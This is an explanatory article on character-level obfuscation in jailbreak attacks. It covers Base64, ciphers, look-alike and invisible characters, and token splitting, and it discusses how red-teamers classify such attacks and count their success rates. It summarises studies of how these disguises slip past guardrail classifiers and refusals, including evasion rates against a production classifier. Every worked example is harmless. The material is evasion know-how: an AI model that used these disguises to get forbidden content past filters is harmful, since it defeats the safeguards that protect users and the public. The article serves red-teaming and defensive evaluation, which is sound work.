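# Character-level obfuscation in jailbreak attacks and its place in red-teaming taxonomies

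## What an obfuscated jailbreak is and why its classification matters

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce output its safety measures are meant to block. In an obfuscated jailbreak, the attacker rewrites the characters of the forbidden request, using a code, a cipher or look-alike letters, so that a safeguard doesn't detect the meaning but the model can still recover it. This character-level obfuscation is awkward to classify because it can be the whole attack or one step in a longer one. Anyone who keeps a list of attacks has to decide whether to count Base64 as an attack or as a technique that attacks use.

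### How a model reads text

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Before the model receives any text, a separate step splits it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number, so the model does not work on letters directly. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) compares the ways to split text. Using single characters produces very long sequences, while using whole words requires a very large vocabulary and leaves the model unable to handle new words. Developers therefore use a vocabulary that combines common words such as "is", frequent fragments such as "ing" and "cious", and single characters, so that every word can be spelled out.

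The usual way to build such a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes as the most common method at present. The procedure, as *Between words and characters* (2021) explains it, starts from single symbols, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the training text, replaces that pair everywhere with a new symbol, and repeats. To cut up a new text, the tokenizer replays the recorded merges in the same order. If it learned to join "t" with "h", and later "th" with "e", then "the" comes out as one token. A run of letters that seldom stand together triggers few merges and comes out in small pieces. (GPT-2 and some other models run the procedure on bytes, the numbers in which a computer stores characters.)

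So anyone who changes the characters of a sentence usually changes its tokens as well. "Hello, world!" is harmless enough to show how.

ROT13 moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turning `Hello, world!` into `Uryyb, jbeyq!`. It leaves spaces, punctuation and capitalization unchanged and preserves letter patterns, so the double "l" becomes a double "y". Because the alphabet has twenty-six letters, applying ROT13 again restores the original.

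Base64 is a standard format for carrying arbitrary data over channels that accept only plain text. It takes the bytes of the sentence three at a time, splits each set of 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters. The result is `SGVsbG8sIHdvcmxkIQ==`. Thirteen characters have become twenty, the word boundaries have gone, and the same letter can be encoded differently depending on its position among the three bytes. The equals signs pad the last block. There is no key, so anyone who recognises the format can reverse it.

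Substitution can be much lighter. `H3ll0, w0rld!` changes three of thirteen characters, and a person can read it at a glance, but a filter that searches for the exact word "hello" misses it. Replacing the Latin "o" with the Cyrillic one would leave the sentence looking the same on most screens, though the computer stores the two letters under different numbers.

All of these are transforms, rules that turn one text into another without querying the model under attack. The same rule can apply to any text, whether a greeting or a forbidden request.

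### Safety training, refusals and guardrails

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describe where a model's restrictions come from. Training on internet-scale text gives a model general abilities, some of which its developer does not want it to use. The developer then trains it further on example answers and on human comparisons between answers (the second method is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The part of this work that teaches the model to decline harmful requests is called safety training, and a response that declines is called a refusal. Safety training curbs the unwanted abilities but does not necessarily remove them, so attackers can try to recover them. The human judgments used in training also vary and contain errors, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways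 to fool AI*.

A guardrail classifier is a separate model or filter that screens inputs, outputs or whole exchanges for forbidden content. It can stop an exchange even where the main model would have complied. Vassilev and colleagues consider it supplementary assurance. They warn that attackers can also target the classifier, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. Developers now combine such measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy, called defence-in-depth, as layering safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring so that the failure of one does limited damage.

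With several layers in place, "the jailbreak worked" becomes a rather coarse statement. A disguised request may slip past an input filter and then meet a refusal. Or the model may decode it and answer in plain English, which leaves an output filter with nothing unusual to decode. A useful record of the finding needs to name the layer that failed as well as the disguise. (The standard explanation of why the disguise can defeat safety training is that the training covered ordinary text better than encoded text.)

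### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a blog page, quotes his definitions. An attack is prompt injection only if untrusted text is joined to a trusted prompt that an application's developer wrote. Jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself.

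A user who asks a chatbot for forbidden content, whether in Base64 or in plain words, is attempting a jailbreak. Someone who hides a line in a web page telling an email assistant to forward the reader's inbox is attempting a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind indirect because it comes from a third party through outside content. Forwarding mail is not forbidden, so the assistant's error would be following an instruction from the wrong person.

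OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, instead treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. The two overlap when a user overrides the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) to get unsafe output. They may also be harder to separate inside a model than in a definition. Willison reports 2026 research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell which found that models cannot reliably tell their own privileged text from untrusted user input.

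For someone who records findings, though, the better reason to keep the terms apart is practical. *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a guide from the testing vendor Promptfoo, explains that prompt injection exploits how an application handles outside data, while jailbreaking targets the model's safety training, so the two need different fixes. Attackers can use obfuscation for either, encoding an instruction hidden in a web page as easily as a request in the chat.

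MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, broadens the term in a different way, to include changes to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Character-level obfuscation changes only the input, so the narrower sense is enough here.

### Red teaming and what a success rate counts

Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often by attacking it. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide pairs it with ordinary evaluations, which measure whether a system behaves as intended, while red teaming probes how the system responds to adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs. A single-turn attack uses one message, while a multi-turn attack uses several, and the earlier exchanges affect the result.

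When red teaming only has to show that a failure is possible, one good example is enough. When testers want a number, they usually report an attack success rate, but definitions of it differ. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) says the term typically means the proportion of attempts that breach the safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name is misleading because the published figures reflect the share of attack goals met. A goal is what the attacker wants the system to output or do, whatever the method.

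The success rate per attempt can be much lower than the success rate per objective. Suppose a tester tries ten objectives five times each, and six of the objectives succeed exactly once. The success rate is then 12% per attempt (six of fifty) and 60% per objective (six of ten).

Retrying substantially raises the second kind of figure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request that works one time in a hundred therefore has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues use 392 because one published method drew that many responses per request. Its inventors reported 89% success for it, against 31% for a rival method that got a single response per request. Because the number of attempts differed so much, these results cannot support their conclusion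 that their method was more effective.

The same paper has a starker example that involves no jailbreak. An earlier study had sent 160 plain requests once each to a small Llama 2 chat model and counted 31% as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request fifty times, at a setting that makes the model's choice of words much more random, and found at least one success for 83% of them. They used a somewhat different judge (the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success), and many of the requests were barely harmful, so neither figure is a good measure of the model's safety. But the gap shows how much a success rate can change without a new attack. A success rate for "Base64" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tries it covers and who or what judged them.

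### Why the categories matter

A taxonomy is an agreed scheme of categories. Vassilev and colleagues present theirs as a common language for later standards and practice guides to build on. They say one scheme can serve many models because the techniques for getting around restrictions are often the same whatever the restrictions protect, so a taxonomy can classify the techniques without listing every kind of misuse. This separates an attack's method from its objective but leaves open how finely to divide the methods.

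How a taxonomy divides attacks affects even people who never read it. A tester with a limited budget may try something from each category, so a taxonomy that lists ROT13, Base64 and Morse code separately will lead them to spend more of that budget on ciphers. Colleagues who read the tester's results also use the category to understand what happened and work out who should fix it. If the failure is listed under encoding, they will look at how the safeguards treat encoded text, whereas if it is listed under multi-turn escalation, they will look at whether anything monitors the conversation as a whole.

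Comparisons between systems also depend on the categories. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests leading models' safeguards against widely accessible jailbreaks in offensive cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. To meet its minimal standard, developers must mitigate a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks, and several leading models do not yet meet it. Any such standard needs an agreed definition of what counts as one jailbreak.

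### One finding and several ways to count it

Suppose a tester opens a conversation with innocuous questions, escalates over several messages, and then sends the decisive request in Base64. The model decodes it and complies. MITRE lists "Obfuscation and transformation" and "Multi-turn escalation / Crescendo" as jailbreak strategies, and this finding fits both. The tester could record it as one success under one heading, as two successes, or as one success with two labels.

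The effect grows over a whole test campaign. Take an invented one with ten placeholder objectives. The tester tries each objective once in a single Base64 message, once in an escalating conversation in plain text, and once in an escalating conversation with the request in Base64. The successes are one, three and six, which makes ten successes in thirty attempts. Here is what the tester's report would show:

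| How the tester files the combined attempts | Obfuscation | Multi-turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, under multi-turn | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| One attack, under obfuscation | 7 of 20 (35%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Two attacks | 7 of 20 (35%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| One attack with two techniques | 1 of 10 alone (10%) | 3 of 10 alone (30%) | 10 of 30 (33%), including 6 of 10 for the pair |

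The model behaved the same way in every row, yet its failure rate on obfuscation is 10% or 35% depending on how the attacks are classified. Encoding and conversation also switch places as the bigger weakness between the first row and the second. Counting two attacks avoids the choice between headings but double-counts ten attempts and six successes.

A reader can work out the other three rows from the last one, but can't work out the last row from any of the others. Its drawback is that ten transforms and five conversational strategies make fifty possible pairs, most of which no tester will try often enough to get a stable rate. Labeling an attack as Base64 also doesn't show that the encoding affected the result. In the invented campaign the encoding seems to help, with six successes against three for the plain conversation, but ten objectives are too few to be confident of that, and a tester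 who ran only the combined version couldn't tell whether the encoding helped at all.

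## How character-level obfuscation works

A safeguard can miss the meaning of an encoded request that the model recovers, even when the two are similar programs. Following a harmless string through the system helps show why.

### From disguised text to an answer

The Base64 form of "Hello, world!" is `SGVsbG8sIHdvcmxkIQ==`. The tokenizer splits this string into short runs of characters that mean little by themselves. A filter that searches for "hello" finds no match. A guardrail classifier that is itself a language model receives similar fragments and can detect the greeting only if it can decode them.

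The main model then has to reconstruct the sentence. It may write out the decoded text first, or decode it internally and show only the answer. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) gave models tasks rewritten with substitution ciphers, some reversible and some not. The models did slightly but consistently better with the reversible ciphers across four datasets and six models. An analysis of the models' internals also found evidence that they can decode such input without writing it out.

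Unusual tokens alone do surprisingly little damage to a model's performance. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three small chat models on ordinary text split into tokens in ways that were absent from their training. When the text was split into single characters, the best model kept 90.8% of its normal performance across 20 benchmarks and the worst kept 62.0%. Finer splits generally did more harm. These tests left the characters unchanged, whereas a cipher requires the model to undo a substitution as well as handle unusual tokens.

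Once the model has recovered the request, it answers or refuses, as it would with a plain request, but it may refuse less often.

### The chain of probabilities

An attempt gets a useful answer only if four things happen in order:

P(success) = P(not blocked) × P(correctly decoded | not blocked) × P(not refused | not blocked, decoded) × P(useful answer | not blocked, decoded, not refused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability covers only the attempts that passed the earlier steps, so the formula holds even if the steps aren't independent.

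Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester sends a placeholder request 1,000 times in plain text and 1,000 times in Base64.

| Step | Plain text | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Not blocked by the input filter | 10% | 60% |
| Correctly decoded | 100% | 90% |
| Not refused | 5% | 30% |
| Useful answer | 95% | 85% |
| All four | about 0.5% | about 13.8% |

When the request is encoded in Base64, 600 attempts pass the filter. The model decodes 540 of them and answers 162, and about 138 of those answers are useful. The plain request gets about five useful answers. Encoding makes the attacker six times as likely to pass the filter and six times as likely to avoid a refusal. Together these would produce a 36-fold gain, but decoding errors and poorer answers reduce it to about 29-fold.

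A system that also screens outputs needs one more factor, the chance that the answer gets past the output filter.

The decoding step is easy to overlook because a model that can't decode a request looks safe. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, which include failures to understand. When they sent 32 forbidden requests in ROT13, 62% of GPT-4's responses and 91% of Claude v1.3's were unclear. Both models answered few of the requests, but mostly because they decoded them poorly, so the result is weak evidence about their safety training. Those models are obsolete, but scoring still has to distinguish failures to understand from refusals.

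Wei and colleagues did not grade the quality of the on-topic answers, so their results stop at the third step. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the fourth. The Anthropic researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them using ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice science questions with known answers. In an audit of transcripts from three Claude models, decoding success correlated strongly with performance on the questions (r = 0.793). Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, failed mainly at decoding.

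A judge that only checks for refusal phrases could count a confused reply to a garbled request as a successful jailbreak.

### Why a model may decode a request and still not refuse it

The standard explanation comes from Wei and colleagues, who call it mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so the model acquires abilities that safety training never covers. If an attacker writes a request in a form the model learned to follow in pretraining but never learned to refuse, the model may respond as though the request were harmless.

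Base64 fits this account well. It is common on the internet, so a large model plausibly learns to read it, while people who write examples of requests to refuse have little reason to write them in Base64. If this explanation is right, a model too weak to read Base64 shouldn't be vulnerable to it. Wei and colleagues found this pattern with their main Base64 attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 91% of the requests and on-topic answers to 3%. GPT-4 gave no unclear responses and answered 34% of the requests, compared with 3% when they were in plain text.

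GPT-4 refused the other 66%, so a good deal of its safety training carried over to Base64, and the mismatch is a matter of degree.

Wei and colleagues describe a second cause of failure, competing objectives, in which the attacker exploits a conflict between the model's training to be helpful, or to continue a text naturally, and its training to be safe. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement. The request can be in ordinary English, so the attack doesn't depend on a gap in what safety training covered. An attacker can use both causes at once, for example by combining Base64 with such an instruction.

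The researchers who proposed mismatched generalisation acknowledged that they could confirm it only indirectly, because companies do not release the models for inspection. *Base64 Encoding Strategy*, Promptfoo's documentation for a testing tool, says that safety training rarely includes encoded content, but it offers no evidence, and an outsider can't easily check. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says that why safeguards fail remains insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses mismatched generalisation as the starting point for experiments on whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

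This seems to be the best available explanation of why encodings have worked. We can't use it to predict whether a particular model will refuse a particular encoding, since a developer can add encoded requests to the safety training at any time.

### Two failures that look alike

The common claim that an encoding "got past the safeguards" can mean that a filter couldn't read the text, that the main model read it and did not refuse, or both.

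The filter fails because it doesn't recognize the forbidden request. A word filter can't decode anything, and a guardrail classifier may be smaller than the model it protects and less able to decode text. Wei and colleagues note that a model that can't decode Base64 text can't flag it in the input or the output. The main model, by contrast, recovers the forbidden request and answers it anyway.

A tester can tell a classifier failure from a refusal failure in the main model by changing one thing at a time. If the classifier flags the plain request but passes the encoded one, the encoding caused the miss. If the main model, with no filter in front of it, refuses the plain request but answers the encoded one correctly, its refusals haven't carried over to the encoding. Asking the model to decode a harmless sentence under the same transform shows whether it can read the encoding.

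With the invented numbers, two different fixes produce the same overall success rate, so the rate can't show which weakness remains. If a developer repairs the filter so that only 10% of the Base64 requests pass it, as with plain text, success falls from 13.8% to 2.3%. Success also falls to 2.3% if the developer leaves the filter alone and trains the model to answer only 5% of the Base64 requests it decodes.

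*DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that decoding the text before it reaches a guardrail classifier improved the rate of successful defence by 18.58%, with no further training of the classifier. The classifier had therefore missed some attacks only because their text was obfuscated. The result does not show how the main model would have responded to the requests.

The main model sometimes fails only partially. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested seven open models, including several that write out their reasoning before they answer. When given an encoded harmful request, these reasoning models often decoded it, identified it as harmful, began to comply and then corrected themselves. The final answer could look safe while the reasoning contained part of what the model should have withheld. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends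 on whether users can see the reasoning.

Sarabamoun attributes the success of encoded requests partly to preprocessing software that decodes them automatically. His experiment did not isolate any such software. Models can decode Base64 themselves, so mismatched generalisation explains the result without preprocessing software.

### Five families of disguise

The disguises fall into five rough groups. Each example below disguises the word `hello`. In the fourth row, `[ZWSP]` stands for a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen.

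| Family | Examples | What happens to the tokens | What a person sees | What it mainly misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encodings | `aGVsbG8=` (Base64), `68 65 6c 6c 6f` (hexadecimal) | Fragments of letters and digits replace the word | Obvious code | Filters that do not decode, and sometimes the model's refusals |
| Substitution ciphers | `khoor` (each letter moved three places), `svool` (alphabet reversed) | Short, rare letter groups replace the word | Nonsense words, often with normal spacing | Filters that do not decode, and sometimes the model's refusals |
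| Look-alike characters | `hellо` (with a Cyrillic "о"), `h3ll0` | The word breaks up around the changed characters | The same word, or an odd spelling of it | Exact-match filters, and human reviewers if the match is close |
| Invisible or control characters | `hel[ZWSP]lo` | Extra tokens appear inside the word | `hello` | Exact-match filters and human reviewers |
| Splitting or reordering | `h-e-l-l-o`, `olleh` | The word becomes separate letters or unfamiliar groups | A readable word or a small puzzle | Word filters, and classifiers that do not restore the order |

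The last column gives the usual target. Any of the five can also weaken the main model's refusals if its safety training didn't cover that kind of text.

Unlike Base64, substitution ciphers usually preserve word lengths, which gives a reader or a model a clue to the original text. The families overlap. Sarabamoun classifies ROT ciphers and `h3ll0`-style spelling as encodings, along with Base64, which is reasonable if the techniques are grouped by how a program would reverse them. The table puts `h3ll0` with the look-alikes because a person can read it directly.

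In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) measured how disguising text changes its tokens and how well models can decode it. They disguised 501 harmless texts in nine ways. One was a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places, so "The only limit is your imagination" becomes `wkh rqob olplw lv brxu lpdjlqdwlrq`. The figures below show token counts from a GPT-4 tokenizer and the share of texts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, decoded perfectly without being shown examples.

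| Disguise | Tokens compared with plain text | Decoded perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher, three places | 2.48 times | 98% |
| Reversed alphabet (Atbash) | 2.44 times | 92% |
| Morse code | 6.90 times | 96% |
| Bacon cipher (each letter becomes five As and Bs) | 7.93 times | 0% |
| Rail fence (letters reordered in a zigzag) | 2.28 times | 0% |

The number of tokens doesn't determine whether a model can decode an obfuscated text. Morse code is almost as long as the Bacon cipher, but the model could read only one of them. The rail fence cipher adds fewer tokens than the Caesar cipher, yet the model couldn't decode it at all. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only the obfuscations that occur in their pretraining text, and *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

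Familiarity strongly affects which ciphers a model can read, but the set of readable ciphers isn't fixed. When Maskey and colleagues put one example of each disguise in the prompt, the share of Caesar cipher texts that GPT-4o decoded perfectly rose from 66% to 90%. With the same examples, the reasoning model o4-mini decoded 88% of the reversed-alphabet texts, while GPT-4o decoded 17%. The results in *ICL CIPHERS* also suggest that models can learn an unfamiliar substitution from context.

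Look-alike characters resemble ordinary letters only to people. A text model represents the Cyrillic "о" and the Latin "o" as unrelated characters until training connects them. Other look-alikes include the full-width letters used in East Asian typography and the bold or script letters meant for mathematics. A person recognises these at once, but the tokenizer may have to split them into individual bytes.

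Invisible characters can also make a reviewer and a model read different text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes control characters that reverse the direction in which text appears, to support languages written from right to left. If one of these precedes the stored text `olleh`, the reviewer sees `hello` on screen while the model receives `olleh`. Unicode also has a set of deprecated "tag" characters that most programs do not display, so a reviewer may see no text at all. A screenshot does not preserve the underlying characters, so the record of a finding needs to include them.

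Splitting is the mildest of the five when it only puts hyphens between letters. Reordering can be much harder to decode. A rail fence cipher with three rows turns `helloworld` into `holelwrdlo`. The letters themselves are unchanged, so looking them up one by one doesn't help, and the model has to work out where each one belongs.

### The same text in different tokens

An attacker can change the tokens without changing any characters. Llama 3's tokenizer normally splits "penguin" into `p` and `enguin`, but its vocabulary also allows `peng` and `uin`. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that small open models still understood text split in non-standard ways, though their accuracy fell gradually as the split moved further from the normal one. It also found that some splits led the models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

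Changing only how a request is split into tokens works much like character-level obfuscation but falls outside the definition, because the attacker doesn't rewrite the text. Human readers and text filters both receive the original request. Most users send a chatbot a string, which the service's tokenizer splits in the normal way. For this attack, someone must submit the tokens directly, for example by running an open model on their own computer. A taxonomy can list the attack next to the character-level techniques if it records that requirement.

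Geh and colleagues argue that pretraining is large enough for models to understand text split into tokens in many different ways, while safety training is too small for refusals to carry over as far. But Zheng and colleagues found that models learn to answer oddly split text fluently during instruction tuning, the later and smaller stage that trains them to follow requests. Before that stage, models understand some of the meaning but tend to imitate what look like spelling mistakes and drift into nonsense. Since a habit learned from a fairly small amount of later training can carry over to unusual tokens, the size of the training can't be the whole reason why refusals carry over less well. Wei and colleagues had suspected something similar, that training to follow instructions generalises better than training to refuse, but it isn't clear why it would.

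### Disguise against recoverability

A stronger disguise gets more requests past the filter but makes them harder for the model to decode. To continue the invented example, suppose the tester replaces Base64 with an obscure cipher. The filter passes 95% of the requests, but the model decodes only 15% of those. It answers half of the ones it decodes, and 60% of the answers are useful. The success rate is 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.60, or about 4.3%. The cipher is better than Base64 at avoiding both the filter and a refusal, but the attack succeeds only about a third as often.

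*Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Sun, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of trade-off. Making the disguise more complex without changing anything else brought diminishing returns.

Decoding is also usually partial. In the tests by Maskey and colleagues, one model changed the opening of a sentence from "Patients with hypertension" to "patience with your expectations" but got the rest right. Another kept the structure of a sentence about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, but made it about the construction of "blue box9". The second attempt still scored 0.70 out of 1 on a measure of how many characters match, even though it no longer mentioned CRISPR. A decoded request can therefore score high on similarity while missing the one word it depended on, and the attacker then gets a fluent but useless answer to a different question.

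Even when the model decodes the request, the effort can make its answer worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues compared it with how often each jailbreak evaded the classifier that Anthropic uses on its stronger models. Most of the jailbreaks almost never evaded it. Complex ciphers did so in 52% to 92% of attempts, depending on the cipher and the model, but cost roughly a third of the model's performance on the science questions. (The researchers measured evasion on 25 harmful biology requests and performance on the harmless questions, so the two figures describe different prompts.)

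The trade-off depends on the model. Averaged over all 28 jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance, and Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. A stronger model may lose little performance on a cipher that a weaker one can't decode, so an attacker can use a heavier disguise for the same loss. If the classifier doesn't improve along with the model, the attacker's best choice shifts towards heavier disguise.

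Not every jailbreak involves this trade-off. Zhu and colleagues also tested an automated method that adds a misleading opening but leaves the question in plain text, so the model has nothing to decode. It evaded the classifier in 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced performance by less than 5%.

### Where the class ends

Wei and colleagues sort obfuscation into character, word and prompt levels. ROT13, Morse code and spellings such as `h3ll0` change characters, replacing "steal" with "pilfer" changes a word, and translating a request into another language changes the whole prompt. They treat all three as cases of mismatched generalisation, so the cause of the failure doesn't distinguish character-level obfuscation from the other two. For example, a request in a language that safety training neglected may succeed for the same reason as one in Base64.

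It is better to classify an attack by how the attacker changed the text. A change is character-level if a program could undo it by working on the characters alone, without using the meaning of any word. Base64 encoding and inserting zero-width spaces are both character-level changes. Translation is not, because undoing it requires knowledge of both languages. Metaphor is not either, because no rule about letters can recover the intended meaning. Role-play usually leaves the request readable and changes the situation around it, and Wei and colleagues explain it mainly by competing objectives.

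Some techniques are hard to classify. Wei and colleagues treat Pig Latin, which turns `hello` into `ellohay`, as a word-level change, though its rule only moves and adds letters. They also put payload splitting, in which the attacker breaks a sensitive word into pieces and has the model join them, at the word level. A program can easily strip out hyphens inside a word, but if the pieces are scattered through a prompt with instructions for assembling them, it would have to interpret those instructions to recover the word. By this test, adding hyphens is character-level obfuscation but scattering the pieces isn't, even if both hide the same word.

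## How well obfuscation works now and what stops it

Character-level obfuscation worked on most of the small open models in a 2025 study. By mid-2026, the best-defended commercial systems stopped most of it, but some other leading systems were still vulnerable to attacks that can include it. The studies behind these results define success differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

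### Small open models

Sarabamoun tested character changes mostly on their own. He took ten requests for forbidden content, such as hate speech and private information, and rewrote them with 15 transforms, in up to five versions each. He sent the results to seven open models with between 3.8 and 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size), making more than 2,800 attempts in total. He doesn't mention a guardrail classifier in front of the models, so the success rates below mostly reflect whether the models themselves refused.

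| Model | Invisible and control characters | Look-alike characters | Splitting and reordering | Encodings and ciphers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8 billion | 52% | 42% | 44% | 94% | 58.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 76% | 92% | 84% | 90% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 84% | 80% | 70% | 78% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 28% | 26% | 66% | 40% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 82% | 86% | 86% | 60% | 78.5% |
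| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | 56% | 56% | 72% | 72% | 64.0% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 4% | 10% | 32% | 28% | 18.5% |
| Average of the seven | 54.6% | 56.0% | 64.9% | 66.0% | 60.4% |

Sarabamoun concludes that encodings work best, with success rates of 64.3% for Base64 and 67.1% for hexadecimal. But the encoding family beats the splitting and reordering family by only about one percentage point. He also reports 45% to 65% for individual splitting and reordering methods, which is hard to reconcile with that family's average of 64.9%. The ranking of the families is therefore uncertain. The differences between models are much larger, and size doesn't explain them, because the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model resisted better than the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones. Sarabamoun attributes these differences to training and architecture, though he didn't vary either.

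The study's main weakness is that it reports no success rate for the same ten requests in plain text, so readers can't tell how much the disguise added. Mistral's 92% for look-alike letters may be high because the letters got past its refusals, or because it answers most such requests anyway. The grading relied partly on keywords, with human review of unclear cases. Every family rate in the table is an even whole number, which suggests that each is based on only 50 attempts. Because all the attempts come from ten requests, Sarabamoun's 95% confidence intervals of about four points either side are probably too narrow.

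### What a cipher costs a stronger model

Zhu and colleagues asked how much of a model's ability survives a jailbreak. Their 28 jailbreaks came from three places: Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, expert red-teamers at the British and American government AI institutes, and published research. The researchers applied each one to five multiple-choice tests in biology and related science, using five Claude models, one of them in two settings. They define the jailbreak tax as a relative loss of accuracy:

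loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% normally and averaged 39.1% under the jailbreaks. It lost 25.5 percentage points, or 39.5% of its normal score. Here are the weakest and strongest configurations on all five tests.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, plain → jailbroken | Loss |
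|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
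| Average loss | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the Opus average comes from CloningScenarios. Over the other four tests its loss was about 3.5%.

The correlation between decoding and performance suggests that the stronger models lost less performance largely because they could decode more. Base64, Morse code and `h3ll0`-style spelling caused almost no loss in the more capable models. The loss tended to be larger when a jailbreak added more tokens to the question (a rank correlation of 0.69), but the improbability of the added text did not predict it well. However, Maskey and colleagues found a short cipher that their model couldn't read at all. The loss also depended on the kind of question. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly needs recall.

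Zhu and colleagues set up the test to favour the attacker. They phrased every question in ten ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak, which makes sense for a safety estimate because a competent attacker would also try several phrasings. Two other features of the test probably make the loss look smaller than it would be in practice. In the two-turn phrasings, the answer options were in plain text, so a model that had decoded only part of the question could still use them. Guessing also scores 25% on a test with four options, so Haiku's 39.1% on GPQA Diamond is much closer to chance than a 39.5% loss suggests.

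Obfuscation seems to reduce a model's performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools. Nine jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40.0% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the single-turn tests. ROT13 reduced it by only 1.7%, while Morse code reduced it by 60.7%. When the researchers applied the jailbreaks unchanged, the agent decoded the instruction once and then did everything else in plain text, where a monitor could read it. Even when told to keep using the cipher, it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher.

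Even if a jailbroken model keeps its abilities, an attacker gains little when a classifier blocks the exchange, as Anthropic's did for most of the jailbreaks. Some elaborate ciphers evaded it at rates of 52% to 92%, but those rates come from only 25 requests. A rate of 52% is 13 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 70%. An observed rate of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

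"Evaded" here means only that the classifier didn't block the exchange. A refusal or a garbled reply can also pass, so the rate doesn't show how often the attacker got useful harmful content. One also can't simply combine the evasion rates with the retained performance, because the same prompt might not give an attacker both the best evasion and the best answers. The best phrasing for the stronger models most often had the model write out the decoded question first, and an exchange classifier could read that text.

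Two attacks that don't use ciphers worked better than those that do. One jailbreak that uses injected instructions evaded the classifier in 84% of cases on two of the three protected models, with a loss of 10% to 14%. The automated method that leaves the question in plain text did even better.

### Combinations against the leading systems

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* covers commercial systems current in July 2026. FAR.AI's researchers collected 67 reusable attack parts, most adapted from publicly known jailbreaks and a few developed in house. Of these, 23 carry the forbidden request and can each serve as an attack alone. Another 21 strengthen an attack without carrying the request, for example by giving the model a persona. The rest are 17 transforms and 6 fixed follow-up messages. All the parts are static, so none of them adapts to the model's replies.

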